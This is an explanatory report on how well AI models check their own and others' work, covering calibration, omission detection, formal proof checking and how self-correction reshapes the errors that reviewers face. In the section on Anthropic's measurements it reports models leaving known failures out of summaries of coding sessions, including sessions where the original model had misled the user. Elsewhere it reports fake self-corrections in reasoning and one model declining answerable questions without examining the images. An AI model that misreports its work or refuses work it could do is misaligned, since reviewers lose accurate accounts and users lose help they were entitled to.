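Models gained least from checking their own answers, slightly more from checking answers from other models in their family, and most from checking answers from other families. Models that solved problems more accurately accepted a larger share of their own wrong answers, and they gained no more from self-checking than weaker models did. After reasoning training, Qwen models were much better at solving problems and at checking other families' work, but they accepted more of their own mistakes.

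Lu and colleagues suggest that reasoning models gain little from a separate self-check because they have already checked their work while solving a problem. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1% to 2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. If the models had already removed the mistakes they could recognise, most of those left for a second check would be ones they could not detect. However, the phrases are weak evidence of real checking, since models also produce fake corrections.

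The advantage of checking across families may be smaller than it looks. The researchers averaged each checker's results over all the solvers in a group, so a strong model's cross-family score came largely from checking weaker models. Weaker solvers leave more room for improvement, and their mistakes may be easier to spot. The averages therefore don't show whether someone who used their best model to write an answer could use a different, possibly weaker model to find the mistakes in it.

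A further analysis of 12 of the models does suggest that similar reasoning makes errors harder to catch. The more alike two models' solutions were, the more often one model accepted the other's wrong answers. This supports Bronsdon's choice of a second model family to review code, and it points to a risk for the many organisations in the LeadDev survey that rely on agents to review code the same agents wrote. None of the nine tasks involved code, though, so an organisation would have to measure the gain from a second family on its own work.

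A model could also favour its own work simply because it knows the work is its own. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 describes a pre-release test in which the model rated records of an agent's work. Anthropic told it either that Claude had produced them or that another AI had. Opus 4.8 was no more lenient when told the work was Claude's. But a smaller model had produced all the records, so the test could not show whether Opus 4.8 overlooks the kinds of mistakes it makes itself.

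### Training a model to check

Rewarding a model for right final answers trains checking only indirectly. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained checking directly. For each of three sizes of Qwen2.5, they trained one copy to solve mathematics problems and another only to judge whether its own solutions were right. They rewarded the second copy when its judgment matched that of a program that had the known answer. Half of the solutions it judged were right and half were wrong, so approving everything would earn the reward only half the time.

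The researchers then had all the models judge solutions written by a different model. Guessing would be right about half the time.

| Model size | Correct verdicts before training | After training to solve | After training to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3 billion parameters | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7 billion parameters | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

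Training to check answers improved the verdicts of all three models. Training to solve problems did little for the smallest model and made the mid-sized one worse, which fits the paper's argument that learning to solve does not teach a model to check. But training to solve helped the largest model almost as much as training to check did, so the argument may not hold for bigger models.

Learning to check also made the models better at solving. Their average accuracy on six sets of mathematics problems was between 0.5 points lower and 1.5 points higher than that of the models trained to solve. The largest model trained to check needed about a quarter as many tokens as the one trained to solve. It was also more likely to reach the right answer when the researchers planted mistakes partway through a solution.

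Training can improve a model's ability to check answers, so weak self-verification in one generation of models need not carry over to the next. But this experiment provides little evidence about blind spots, because the researchers discarded any problem that the model got wrong on every attempt, and those are the problems on which a model is most likely to repeat its mistake when it checks. The method also needs answers that a program can grade, as training to solve problems does. After training, the best of these small models still misjudged three solutions in ten.

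### What Anthropic measured in Opus 4.8

In its May 2026 launch announcement for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic described the model as "around four times less likely than its predecessor" to let flaws in its own code pass without comment. The announcement does not name the test behind this figure, but one test in the system card fits it closely.

Anthropic gave each model a record of a coding session that had partly failed, presented it as the model's own work, and asked for a summary. The failures included failed tests, missing features, and unapproved design decisions. Anthropic did not mention problems in the request, and in some versions it congratulated the model on doing a great job. Opus 4.8 left out important failures in 3.7% of cases. Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model with restricted access, did so in 27.6%, about 7.5 times as often, although Anthropic calls the improvement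 fivefold.

The test therefore measured whether the model reported failures already visible in the record, not whether it could find a bug that no test had exposed. Opus 4.8 also had not written the code. Anthropic explains in its system card for a later model, Claude Mythos 5, that the sessions came from earlier training runs and that it chose ones in which the original model had misled the user. The 3.7% failure rate applies to these deliberately tempting cases, and the rate in ordinary use could be higher or lower. Mythos 5 did slightly worse than Opus 4.8 on the test, but much better than earlier models.

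Honest summaries are still valuable because a reviewer who reads that two tests failed knows where to look, so the catch rate (d) should rise. But unless the model fixes the problems it reports, the summary doesn't change how often the code is wrong. It makes each review more effective, which on its own is a reason to keep reviewing.

Two smaller tests come closer to measuring whether a model can find errors. One included scripts that mishandled faulty data, for example by counting missing values as zero. In the other, the model had to work out what value a program would use when a function in another file silently changed it. Opus 4.8 got a perfect score on both, while Opus 4.7 got a quarter of the second set wrong. Anthropic calls these "toy" evaluations because the code was short and simple compared with real projects.

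Mythos 5 detected the faulty data as reliably as Opus 4.8 but reported it less directly. In one example, a script counted two people with no recorded age as 0 years old. Opus 4.8 corrected the script and reported the change to the user. Mythos 5 kept the zeros to follow the script's "convention", but mentioned that they lowered the results and offered to change them. Someone reading quickly could take that as a description of normal behaviour.

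Anthropic's later models have a mixed record. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that the model gave a surprising number of confident answers when it was actually unsure. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that these models made fewer false claims of having finished a task than previous models did.

### Omissions

Litvak's study of psychology papers gives a better idea of how well models find errors that nobody has pointed out. Litvak planted ten errors in each of ten published papers, including errors in statistics, study design and causal claims. The models found the errors too easily in an early version, so Litvak had to delete information as well as insert mistakes to make the test harder.

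The best system, GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort, found 71 of the 100 errors, and the worst, a commercial reviewing tool, found 30. Opus 4.8 found 52, despite its good record of reporting failures. More reasoning did not clearly help. With high reasoning effort, GPT-5.5 found five more errors and GPT-5.4 found four fewer, but Litvak warns against drawing conclusions from such small differences.

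Together, the systems found 93 errors, and the seven that they all missed were all omissions. For example, Litvak removed one paper's statements about preregistration (publishing the study plan in advance) and about having reported every measure and exclusion. Without those statements, a reader cannot tell whether the researchers reported only the results that suited them, so a careful reviewer would ask about it.

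Pooling helped, but far less than it would have if the systems' mistakes had been independent. In that case, multiplying the miss rates of the 11 listed systems gives a chance of about 1 in 6,500 that all of them would miss a given error, or about 0.015 such errors out of 100. All 11 actually missed seven, so even systems from competing companies tended to miss the same errors.

Litvak did not count false alarms. GPT-5.5 caught 71 planted errors but made 512 comments, about 51 per paper. The other comments may include reports of real faults in the original papers as well as false alarms. Someone would have to read them all to find out, which could use up much of the time the system was supposed to save. Another language model matched the comments to the planted errors, and Litvak checked only some of the matching decisions.

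*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) examines omissions in medical notes. Some doctors now use AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the note. Many developers check the drafts with a second model, which compares the note with the transcript. In the three human audits the paper cites, omissions made up 54% to 86% of the scribes' errors, so a checker that cannot find omissions would miss most errors.

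One study tested eight designs of AI judge on 500 pairs of notes. In each pair, one note was complete and the other had a single fact missing, added or altered. Each judge was scored on how reliably it rated the flawed note below the complete one, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The judges scored 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered facts but only 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions. When the judges saw one note at a time, as they would in practice, none flagged notes with omissions reliably more often than complete ones.

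Rewording the instructions, taking votes among several judgements and automatically optimising the prompt made the judges more or less suspicious of every note, but no better at telling incomplete notes from complete ones. Fox and colleagues argue that the question "is anything missing?" gives a model nothing to examine. A model can test whether 8,053 is prime by trying possible divisors, but nobody has a similar list of possible omissions to check.

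A partial solution was to have the model first list the facts that the transcript establishes and then look for each one in the note, so that it checks for specific facts instead of having to notice what is missing. The best version detected 36.9% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the complete ones. A more cautious version detected 24.6% and wrongly flagged 2.7%. Both versions missed omissions when the missing fact still appeared elsewhere in the note, for example when the note cited an examination finding in the diagnosis but no longer recorded it under the examination.

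Suppose a clinic produces 1,000 notes, 200 of which have an omission, and that the better method works as well there as it did in the study. It would flag about 74 of the 200 notes with omissions and about 50 complete notes. The other 126 notes with omissions would pass. The clinic might well want such a tool, but it could not assume that a note was complete because it passed.

The same method could help with code. A model could list every requirement in a written specification and check the proposed change for each one. It would miss any requirement that nobody wrote down, and if it misread the specification, the list would contain the same mistake. People may have an advantage here. Fox and colleagues cite an earlier study in which doctors caught omissions about as often as objective errors.

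### Proof checkers and software tests

The strongest argument for less human checking comes from external checks. The clearest example is Lean, a language for writing mathematical statements and proofs that a computer can check. A small program at its core accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic and what has come before. Persuasive writing and the model's confidence don't affect the result. If the reasoning has a gap that both the model and a human reader would miss, the check still fails.

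In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem in theoretical computer science, along with a version for Lean. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson explained in *The Mathocalypse* that the result implies that, for many optimisation problems, even slightly beating the standard approximate solutions is NP-hard. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly.

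Someone checking the proof does not have to follow its argument, but still has to confirm that the formal statement in Lean expresses the conjecture. The conjecture is about puzzles with many unknowns, each of which takes one of k values. Every rule links two unknowns, and each value of one allows exactly one value of the other. In some puzzles, at least one choice of values satisfies a fraction 1 − ε or more of the rules, while in others no choice satisfies more than a fraction δ. According to the conjecture, for all positive ε and δ, however small, there is a k for which telling these two kinds of puzzle apart is NP-hard.

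A small translation error could change what has been proved. If the formal statement began "for some ε and δ" instead of "for all", Lean would still accept a valid proof of it, but the theorem would not be new, because mathematicians had already proved that the problem is NP-hard for some values. An error in the formal definition of "NP-hard" could make the statement trivial. The reader therefore has to check the statement and every definition it uses, and confirm that the proof relies on no unproved assumptions, which Lean can list.

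This still greatly reduces the work of review. The statement and its definitions are usually much shorter than the proof, and they take no longer to read when the proof gets longer. Mathematicians can also reuse definitions that others have already examined. People may still read the proof to understand it, but they no longer need to read it to check that it is correct. Where a task has a precise statement and a checker of this kind, an organisation can reasonably review only the statement and not the steps.

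Most software has no complete formal statement of what it should do, so developers rely on tests, which run the program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. But tests cover only the cases that someone wrote. For example, a program that counts the multiples of 3 or 5 up to a given number might make the mistake from the earlier example and count multiples of both twice. It would still pass 14 tests, one for each number from 1 to 14, because the first multiple of both is 15. For 15, it would return 8 instead of 7.

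A Lean proof that the program always returns the right count would cover every number. But if the customer had wanted numbers that are multiples of 3 or 5 but not both, the program would be wrong, and neither the proof nor the tests would show it.

Tests are most convincing when people wrote them before the model started work. Anthropic says that Opus 4.8 can migrate hundreds of thousands of lines of code "with the existing test suite as its bar". This is a good use of tests because the new code should behave like the old code, and the model cannot fit the tests to its own misunderstanding if it is not allowed to edit them. However, the tests cover only the behaviour that earlier developers thought to check. If customers rely on something that nobody tested, such as the order of entries in a report, the model could change it and every test would still pass.

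## Does longer reasoning make wrong answers more confident?

Many tasks have no proof checker and only patchy tests. For these, an organisation might have people review only the outputs that the model marks as uncertain. This protects users only if most of the errors are among the marked outputs. Longer reasoning removes some errors, but if it also makes the model less likely to mark the remaining ones as uncertain, more errors could get through even though the model makes fewer of them.

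### What a confidence score has to do

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 100 wrong. It states 95% confidence in 500 answers and 85% in the other 500, with 50 errors in each group. Its average confidence is 90%, which matches its accuracy, so it is well calibrated on average. But someone who reads only the 500 less confident answers would see 50 errors, the same number they would see on average in 500 answers picked at random.

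A hypothetical overconfident model also makes 100 errors. It assigns 99% confidence to 800 answers, all of them right, and 97% to the other 200, half of them wrong. Reading those 200 answers would expose every error.

Choosing which answers to review therefore depends on discrimination. Calibration helps with setting the cut-off, because it indicates how many errors to expect among the answers nobody reads. Researchers often measure discrimination by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one (ties count as half). An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. To measure calibration error, they group answers by confidence and average the gaps between each group's confidence and its accuracy, weighted by group size. The model whose scores are useless for review has a calibration error of 5 points and an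 AUROC of 0.5. The overconfident model has a calibration error of about 10 points and an AUROC of 0.94.

Real models can also be badly calibrated and still give higher chances to the problems they are more likely to solve. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) compared a model's stated chances of settling 87 open problems in geometric analysis with its results. The chances averaged 61.7%, but the model settled only 9 problems (10.3%). Even so, it settled 6 of the 26 problems it had rated at 70% or higher, and 3 of the other 61.

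Average overconfidence is fairly easy to fix, but the fix may not improve how well the probabilities rank right decisions above wrong ones. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), GPT-4.1 assigned an average probability of 97.3% to 554 decisions, of which only 53.4% were right. Rescaling the probabilities made their average almost equal to the accuracy. The AUROC, which measures the ranking, was 0.64 before and 0.62 after, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

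In *Jev in Medicine* (2026), three models answered PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research. They gave at least 90% confidence to 70% to 77% of their answers, and 12% to 14% of those confident answers were wrong. If a clinic reviewed only the answers below 90% confidence, roughly one in eight of the answers it accepted without review would be wrong. On another set of medical questions, Jev's confidence matched its accuracy more closely than that of OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and better separated right answers from wrong ones, but this did not allow users to accept more answers at a given level of accuracy.

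### Why training favours guessing

Under the usual reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, a model that gives its best answer gets an average reward equal to its chance of being right, while "I don't know" always gets 0. Guessing is therefore better than abstaining whenever the model has any chance of being right. The reward also does not depend on the confidence the model states, so a model with a 30% chance of being right gets the same average reward whether it claims to be 30% or 95% sure.

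Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that benchmarks counting only right answers create the same incentive. They propose telling models the penalty for an error. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses c points, and not answering earns 0. A model with probability p of being right then earns p − (1 − p)c on average by answering, which is positive only when p is greater than c/(1 + c). With a penalty of 3 points, a model should answer only if it has more than a 75% chance of being right.

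Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, kept the reward for right answers but added a penalty for misstated confidence. Their models state a confidence q, between 0 and 1, with each answer. A right answer earns 1 − (1 − q)², and a wrong one earns −q². If the chance of being right is p, the average reward works out as

**p² − (q − p)²**

The second term is zero when q equals p and lowers the reward otherwise, so the best policy is to report the true chance of being right. If that chance is 30%, the average reward is 0.09 when the stated confidence is 30% and −0.33 when it is 95%. When the stated confidence matches the true chance, the average reward is p², which is highest for the answer most likely to be right.

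Under the squared penalty, a model that gives an answer it knows is wrong and states 0% confidence scores exactly 0, which is less than an honest guess scores on average. With a logarithmic penalty, another standard way to score forecasts, an honest 30% guess would average −0.31, so the deliberately wrong answer would score higher. The squared penalty still gives the model no reason to abstain, but it does give it a reason to label its guesses as guesses, which is what a reviewer needs.

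Damani and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. They trained it on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from different paragraphs. For two thirds of the questions, they had removed one or both of the paragraphs needed to answer. They then tested the model on HotpotQA and on six question sets it had not been trained on.

| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy | AUROC | Calibration error | Other sets: accuracy | AUROC | Calibration error |
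|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the base model | 39.7% | 0.54 | 53 points | 53.3% | 0.54 | 40 points |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.50 | 37 points | 53.9% | 0.50 | 46 points |
| Reward with confidence penalty | 62.1% | 0.69 | 3 points | 56.2% | 0.68 | 21 points |

After ordinary reward training, the model's stated confidence was useless for deciding which answers to review. Its calibration improved on HotpotQA, probably because its accuracy rose closer to its inflated confidence, but worsened on the other datasets. The confidence penalty improved both calibration and discrimination with almost no loss of accuracy. Asking the ordinarily trained model to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence helped much less, lowering the calibration error on HotpotQA from 37 to 34 points.

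This is good evidence that overconfidence comes partly from the reward and that developers can reduce it, but weaker evidence that an organisation can rely on the resulting confidence scores. On unfamiliar tasks, stated confidence was still off by 21 points on average, and the model sometimes expressed high confidence in answers that contradicted each other. A separate model trained to predict errors ranked mathematics answers better than the model trained with the confidence penalty (AUROC 0.78 compared with 0.67), but did slightly worse on unfamiliar tasks. An organisation with many graded examples of its own work might therefore do better to train a separate error predictor.

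### Conflicting results

Studies of reasoning models seem to contradict one another. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim et al., 2025) compared reasoning models with ordinary versions of the same models and found that reasoning improved calibration. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang et al., 2025) varied how much models reasoned and concluded that deeper reasoning made them more overconfident. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim et al., 2025) tested whether models abstain (decline to give a definite answer) when a question has none, and found that reasoning training made them abstain less often.

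The results of newer tests conflict just as much. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) gave models instructions for a robot, some of which were ambiguous or referred to missing objects. *EarthRecord* (2026) asked questions about satellite images, including some that could not be answered from the available evidence.

| Study | Models compared | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yoon and colleagues | Six reasoning models and their ordinary versions, about 32 billion parameters | Six sets of answerable questions | Reasoning models better calibrated in 33 of 36 comparisons |
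| Yoon and colleagues | GLM-4 and its reasoning version, GLM-Z1 | TriviaQA, general knowledge | Calibration error fell from 8.4 to 2.9 points; AUROC rose from 0.68 to 0.78 |
| Mei and colleagues | o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, low and high effort | GPQA, difficult science | Accuracy rose by 10.8% and calibration error fell by 5.5% |
| Mei and colleagues | The same two models | Questions they got wrong at every effort level | Calibration error rose by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 for Claude |
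| Kirichenko and colleagues | Two reasoning models and their ordinary versions, 32 and 70 billion parameters | Unanswerable questions | Abstention fell by 24% on average |
| *The Yes-Man Syndrome* | GPT-5.4, from no reasoning to high effort | Robot instructions | More reasoning led to less abstention |
| *EarthRecord* | Current models from several companies | Twelve questions without enough evidence, three runs each | Ten models abstained in at least 30 of 36 runs |

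Yoon and colleagues report identical results for two of their six reasoning models, QwQ and Qwen3. That looks like a copying error, so the count of 33 is slightly uncertain.

Much of the conflict comes from differences in the questions the studies asked. All of Yoon and colleagues' questions have answers, so a model only has to judge how likely its answer is to be right. Kirichenko and colleagues give the example of someone asking how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, without stating the dog's weight. A model has to notice that it can't calculate the dose without the weight, and training on problems with known answers gives it no practice at noticing missing information. Tests of Tülu 3, whose developers released copies from successive stages of training, support this explanation, since the model abstained less often after the stage that rewarded right answers. The effect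 may be reversible, because *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that a different reward made reasoning models abstain more appropriately.

The studies also differ in what they mean by "more reasoning". Yoon and colleagues compared models with different training, while Mei and colleagues compared different amounts of reasoning by the same model, so their results are compatible. When Yoon and colleagues removed the alternatives and backtracking from one model's reasoning, its calibration error on TriviaQA rose from 4 to 16 points and its AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.73. But when they added the word "Wait" to make reasoning models continue, calibration did not reliably improve. Considering alternatives seems to help a model judge its answer, but making it write more afterward may not.

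Changes in accuracy can also disguise overconfidence. A model whose stated confidence is always about 90% becomes better calibrated simply by getting more questions right. This probably explains some of the improvement on GPQA, because Mei and colleagues found that calibration error was low where accuracy was high and rose as accuracy fell. It can't explain all of Yoon and colleagues' findings, because on one set of factual questions GLM-Z1 was 7 points less accurate than GLM-4 but had better calibration and discrimination. Greater accuracy also doesn't guarantee better calibration. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) found that Gemini 3.1 Pro was more accurate than a 32-billion-parameter model on the same 300 questions but had about twice the calibration error.

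Yoon and colleagues' study is the most favourable to reasoning models, but it also has the most discouraging figures for an organisation choosing what to review. On difficult questions outside mathematics, the reasoning models' confidence had AUROCs of only 0.54 to 0.59, so reviewing the least confident answers would have been little better than reviewing a random selection.

All three of the 2025 studies relied on models' stated uncertainty. Another approach is to ask a model the same question several times and use the share of answers that agree as the confidence score. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) compares this method, called repeated sampling, with stated confidence. Repeated sampling can reveal uncertainty that stated confidence misses. For example, a model might give four different answers in five attempts, each with a stated confidence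 of 95%. But agreement shows only that an answer is stable, so repeated sampling cannot reveal an error that the model makes consistently.

Finally, models abstain more when told they can. *EarthRecord* allowed "insufficient evidence" as a response to every question, and Kirichenko and colleagues increased abstention with instructions that described when not to answer. Some newer models abstain too readily. In *EarthRecord*, GPT-6 Astra abstained in 38.8% of its runs on answerable questions that required it to recognise something in the images. In those runs, it usually stopped after two or three steps, mostly without looking at an image. Reviewers would have to handle the 25 questions it declined in all three runs, although Claude Opus 5.5 answered 12 of them correctly every time.

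### Fewer errors, but more of them unflagged

Self-correction could undermine a plan to review only flagged outputs, as this invented example shows. Before self-correction, a model gets 50 of 1,000 answers wrong and flags 40 of those 50 as unsure. Afterwards, it gets 20 wrong and flags 5 of those 20, so the number of wrong answers that go unreviewed rises from 10 to 15.

| | Before self-correction | After self-correction |
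|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 50 | 20 |
| Wrong answers flagged | 40 | 5 |
| Wrong answers not flagged | 10 | 15 |
| Escaped errors if reviewers catch every flagged error | 10 | 15 |
| Escaped errors if reviewers catch 60% of flagged errors | 26 | 17 |

The number of errors falls by 60%, but the number of unflagged errors rises from 10 to 15. This could happen if the model fixed 30 of the errors it had flagged and became confident about 5 of the other 10 flagged errors. Correction alone would not increase the number of unflagged errors, which rises only if some wrong answers lose their flags or some right answers become confidently wrong.

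Mei and colleagues looked at questions that the models got wrong at every level of effort, and their results suggest that flags can disappear in this way. Because accuracy on those questions is zero, the calibration error equals the model's average confidence in its wrong answers. More reasoning raised that confidence by 7 points in o3-mini and 2 points in Claude 3.7 Sonnet. These errors matter most for review because further reasoning did not remove them.

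In the invented example, self-correction leaves users worse off only if reviewers catch more than 6/7 (about 86%) of flagged errors. If reviewers catch all of them, escaped errors rise from 10 to 15. If they catch only 60%, escaped errors fall from 26 to 17, because the model now fixes many of the errors that reviewers had been missing.

But the organisation could easily misjudge the change. Even perfect reviewers would find 5 errors where they used to find 40, which would look like an 87.5% improvement. Managers might then decide that even the flagged outputs hardly need review. They would not see the 15 unflagged errors unless they also audited unflagged outputs.

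Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, found a similar pattern when it compared two versions of Claude on AA-Omniscience, a set of factual questions that models can decline to answer. Accuracy rose from 65.4% for Claude Fable 5 to 67.2% for Fable 5.1. However, among the questions each model did not answer correctly, the share it answered wrongly rose from 63.6% to 72.6%. Per 1,000 questions, wrong answers rose from about 220 to 238, even though the number of questions not answered correctly fell from 346 to 328. The two models may differ in many ways, so this does not show that self-correction caused the change.

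Other developers have moved in the opposite direction. Artificial Analysis (2026) also found that the corresponding share fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. More reasoning does not seem to have caused the drop. Astra scored 44 at high effort and 43 at extra-high effort on Artificial Analysis' net score, which rewards right answers and penalises wrong ones.

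A more accurate model can be a worse choice for this kind of review. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the later version of the test, Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score of 46. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54. Of the questions it did not get right, it gave wrong answers to only 11%. If the net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, the results per 1,000 questions are roughly as follows.

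| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 680 | 220 | 100 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 585 | 45 | 370 |

An organisation that reviewed only the questions in the last column would miss about 220 errors with Fable 5.1 and 45 with Gemini 4 Carbon. Its reviewers would have nearly four times as many questions to check with Gemini as with Fable.

### Is a persuasive chain of reasoning evidence?

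Reasoning models can also support a confident answer with pages of plausible reasoning. That reasoning is evidence for the answer only if right answers come with persuasive reasoning more often than wrong answers do. As a hypothetical example, suppose a model is right 90% of the time, and its reasoning is persuasive for 95% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, 855 would be right and persuasive, and 80 would be wrong and persuasive. An answer with persuasive reasoning would then have a 91.4% chance of being right, hardly more than the 90% a reader could have assumed without looking at the reasoning.

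The real difference is hard to measure, but how careful the reasoning looks is a poor guide to whether the answer is right. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) examined 15,282 traces from 15 models. Reasoning training made models correct themselves, test hypotheses and acknowledge uncertainty more often, but these were not the behaviours most closely associated with right answers. Acknowledging uncertainty often had no relationship with being right, or a negative one. The experiments with inserted hints also showed that some corrections in the reasoning are fake.

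The length of a model's reasoning is also a poor guide to whether its answer is right. *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical tests, found that two open models from OpenAI wrote more on questions they got wrong, but that raising their reasoning effort improved their results overall. Harder questions probably lead to both longer reasoning and more errors, so long reasoning may be a sign of a difficult question even when the extra reasoning helped.

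Programs that predict from a model's reasoning whether its answer is right do not solve the problem either. *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026) tested such programs in fields where errors have serious consequences. One of the better designs had an AUROC of 0.65, which is high enough to help rank outputs for review but far too low to justify accepting an answer because its reasoning looks sound.

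Kirichenko and colleagues found that reasoning models often expressed uncertainty in their working and then gave a definite answer anyway. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that models had internal signs that a problem was unsolvable but did not say so. An organisation could search the working for expressions of doubt, but it would get many false alarms. When Kirichenko and colleagues counted doubts in the working as declining to answer, they wrongly classed more answerable questions as declined, especially for a model trained to question itself at length.

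The working is most useful when it contains a step the reader can check independently, such as the two factors of 8,051 in the earlier example. That step would be just as good evidence without the surrounding explanation.

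## How do the errors left after self-correction differ from those before?

Confidence scores and persuasive reasoning are poor guides to which answers are wrong, so reviewers have to find many errors by examining the outputs. Self-correction removes some kinds of error far more often than others, which changes the mix of errors left for reviewers to find.

### How a filter changes the mix

A simple spelling checker has the same effect. It finds "recieve", which is not a word, but accepts "form" where the writer meant "from". Suppose a draft contains 90 non-words and 10 real words used by mistake, and a proofreader notices 95% of the non-words and half of the misused words. Without the checker, the proofreader catches about 90% of the errors. If the checker fixes all the non-words first, the proofreader catches only 50% of the errors that remain, although none of them has become harder to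 see. Fewer errors escape overall (5 instead of 9 or 10).

The same reasoning applies to any set of error classes. If self-correction removes a net share xₖ of the errors in class k, and a share x of all errors, then that class's share of the remaining errors is its old share multiplied by

**(1 − xₖ) / (1 − x)**

Self-correction increases a type of error's share of the total when it removes a smaller fraction of that type than of errors overall. For example, if a model removes 75% of all its errors but none of its omissions, omissions make up four times as large a share of the remaining errors as they did before.

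The mix of errors can also change for reasons other than filtering. Revision adds some errors by changing right answers to wrong ones. People give a better model harder work, as Anthropic's customers reported doing with Opus 4.7, which leads to different mistakes. An organisation that compares last year's errors with this year's will see all these effects combined.

### The error depth hypothesis

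*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) introduced the error depth hypothesis, the idea that stronger models make errors that are harder to correct. The hypothesis is already spreading as a general finding. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), a case study of mistakes by six newer models, cites it as showing that stronger models' errors "run deeper and resist correction", but Li's evidence is much narrower than that.

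Li gave 500 of the more complicated problems from a set of school mathematics questions to GPT-3.5-Turbo, Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek-Chat. All three are older models, and none is a reasoning model. Li then asked each model to verify the solutions it had got wrong and correct any errors. In a separate test, each model had up to three rounds of checking and solving again. The models also sorted their own errors into setup errors (misinterpreting the problem), logic errors (faulty reasoning) and calculation errors (arithmetic slips). The counts by type in this table are the shares Li reports multiplied by the number of wrong answers.

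| | GPT-3.5-Turbo | Claude 3 Haiku | DeepSeek-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 66.4% | 70.4% | 94.0% |
| Wrong answers | 168 | 148 | 30 |
| Setup errors | 25% (about 42) | 38% (about 56) | 44% (about 13) |
| Logic errors | 13% (about 22) | 25% (about 37) | 33% (about 10) |
| Calculation errors | 62% (about 104) | 37% (about 55) | 22% (about 7) |
| Corrected after one request | 45 (26.8%) | 43 (29.1%) | 5 (16.7%) |
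| Corrected within three rounds | 114 (67.9%) | 90 (60.8%) | 6 (20.0%) |

Li's main comparison, of correction rates after one request, depends on very few answers. If DeepSeek-Chat's true correction rate were 28%, the weaker models' combined rate, it would be expected to fix about eight of its 30 errors. It fixed five, and chance would produce five or fewer about one time in eight. The three-round results are stronger evidence, because a gap between 20% and more than 60% is too large to be due to chance. All of these tests used only answers that Li knew to be wrong, so they do not show how many right answers three rounds of revision would have made wrong.

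Whether the type of error explains the gap is less clear. Li doesn't report a correction rate for each type, which would be the direct test. GPT-3.5-Turbo made far more calculation errors than Claude 3 Haiku, yet it corrected slightly fewer of its errors after one request. If calculation errors were easier to correct, it should have corrected more. The error labels are also doubtful, since a model that misunderstood a problem may not be able to tell that it did, and DeepSeek-Chat's percentages cannot come from all 30 of its errors. Li's text also contradicts the results in places. Li writes that hints about an error's location made every model worse, but DeepSeek-Chat corrected eight errors with a hint and five without.

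For decisions about review, the number of errors of each type matters more than each type's share of the total. DeepSeek-Chat made fewer errors of every type than GPT-3.5-Turbo, with about 94% fewer calculation errors, 69% fewer setup errors and 55% fewer logic errors. "Deeper" errors became a larger share of the total only because calculation errors fell fastest. If the same pattern held for a new model at work, its users would face fewer misread tasks, but the share of errors they caught would still fall.

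Two studies with more models provide better evidence for part of the hypothesis. Lu and colleagues found that stronger solvers accepted a larger share of their own wrong answers, and *First Try Matters* found that reflection removed a smaller share of errors on hard problems than on easy ones. Together, these results make it likely that the errors left after self-correction are, on average, hard for the model to recognise. They don't establish that those errors are mostly misreadings, or that people also find them hard to recognise.

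### Consistent and inconsistent errors

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) wanted to know whether very capable AI would fail by steadily pursuing the wrong goal or by behaving erratically. They ran models on the same questions many times, usually at least 30, and separated the errors that recurred, called bias, from those that varied between runs, called variance.

Their coding test shows how the calculation works. An agent tries to fix a fault in a program, and a set of automated tests checks the result. Suppose the agent's code passes a particular test in a share q of its runs. The average error on that test is then 1 − q, which divides into two parts:

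**1 − q = (1 − q)² + q(1 − q)**

The first part is the squared bias and the second is the variance. Dividing the total variance over all the tests by the total error gives the share of the error that is inconsistent, which Hägele and colleagues call error-incoherence. For example, two agents could each fail 20 of 100 tests on average. If one always fails the same 20 tests, q is 0 for those tests and 1 for the others, so its variance is zero and none of its error is inconsistent. If the other has an 80% chance of passing each test, its variance is 0.16 per test out of an average error of 0.2, so 80% of its error is inconsistent. Both agents would get the same result on a benchmark that reports only the average score.

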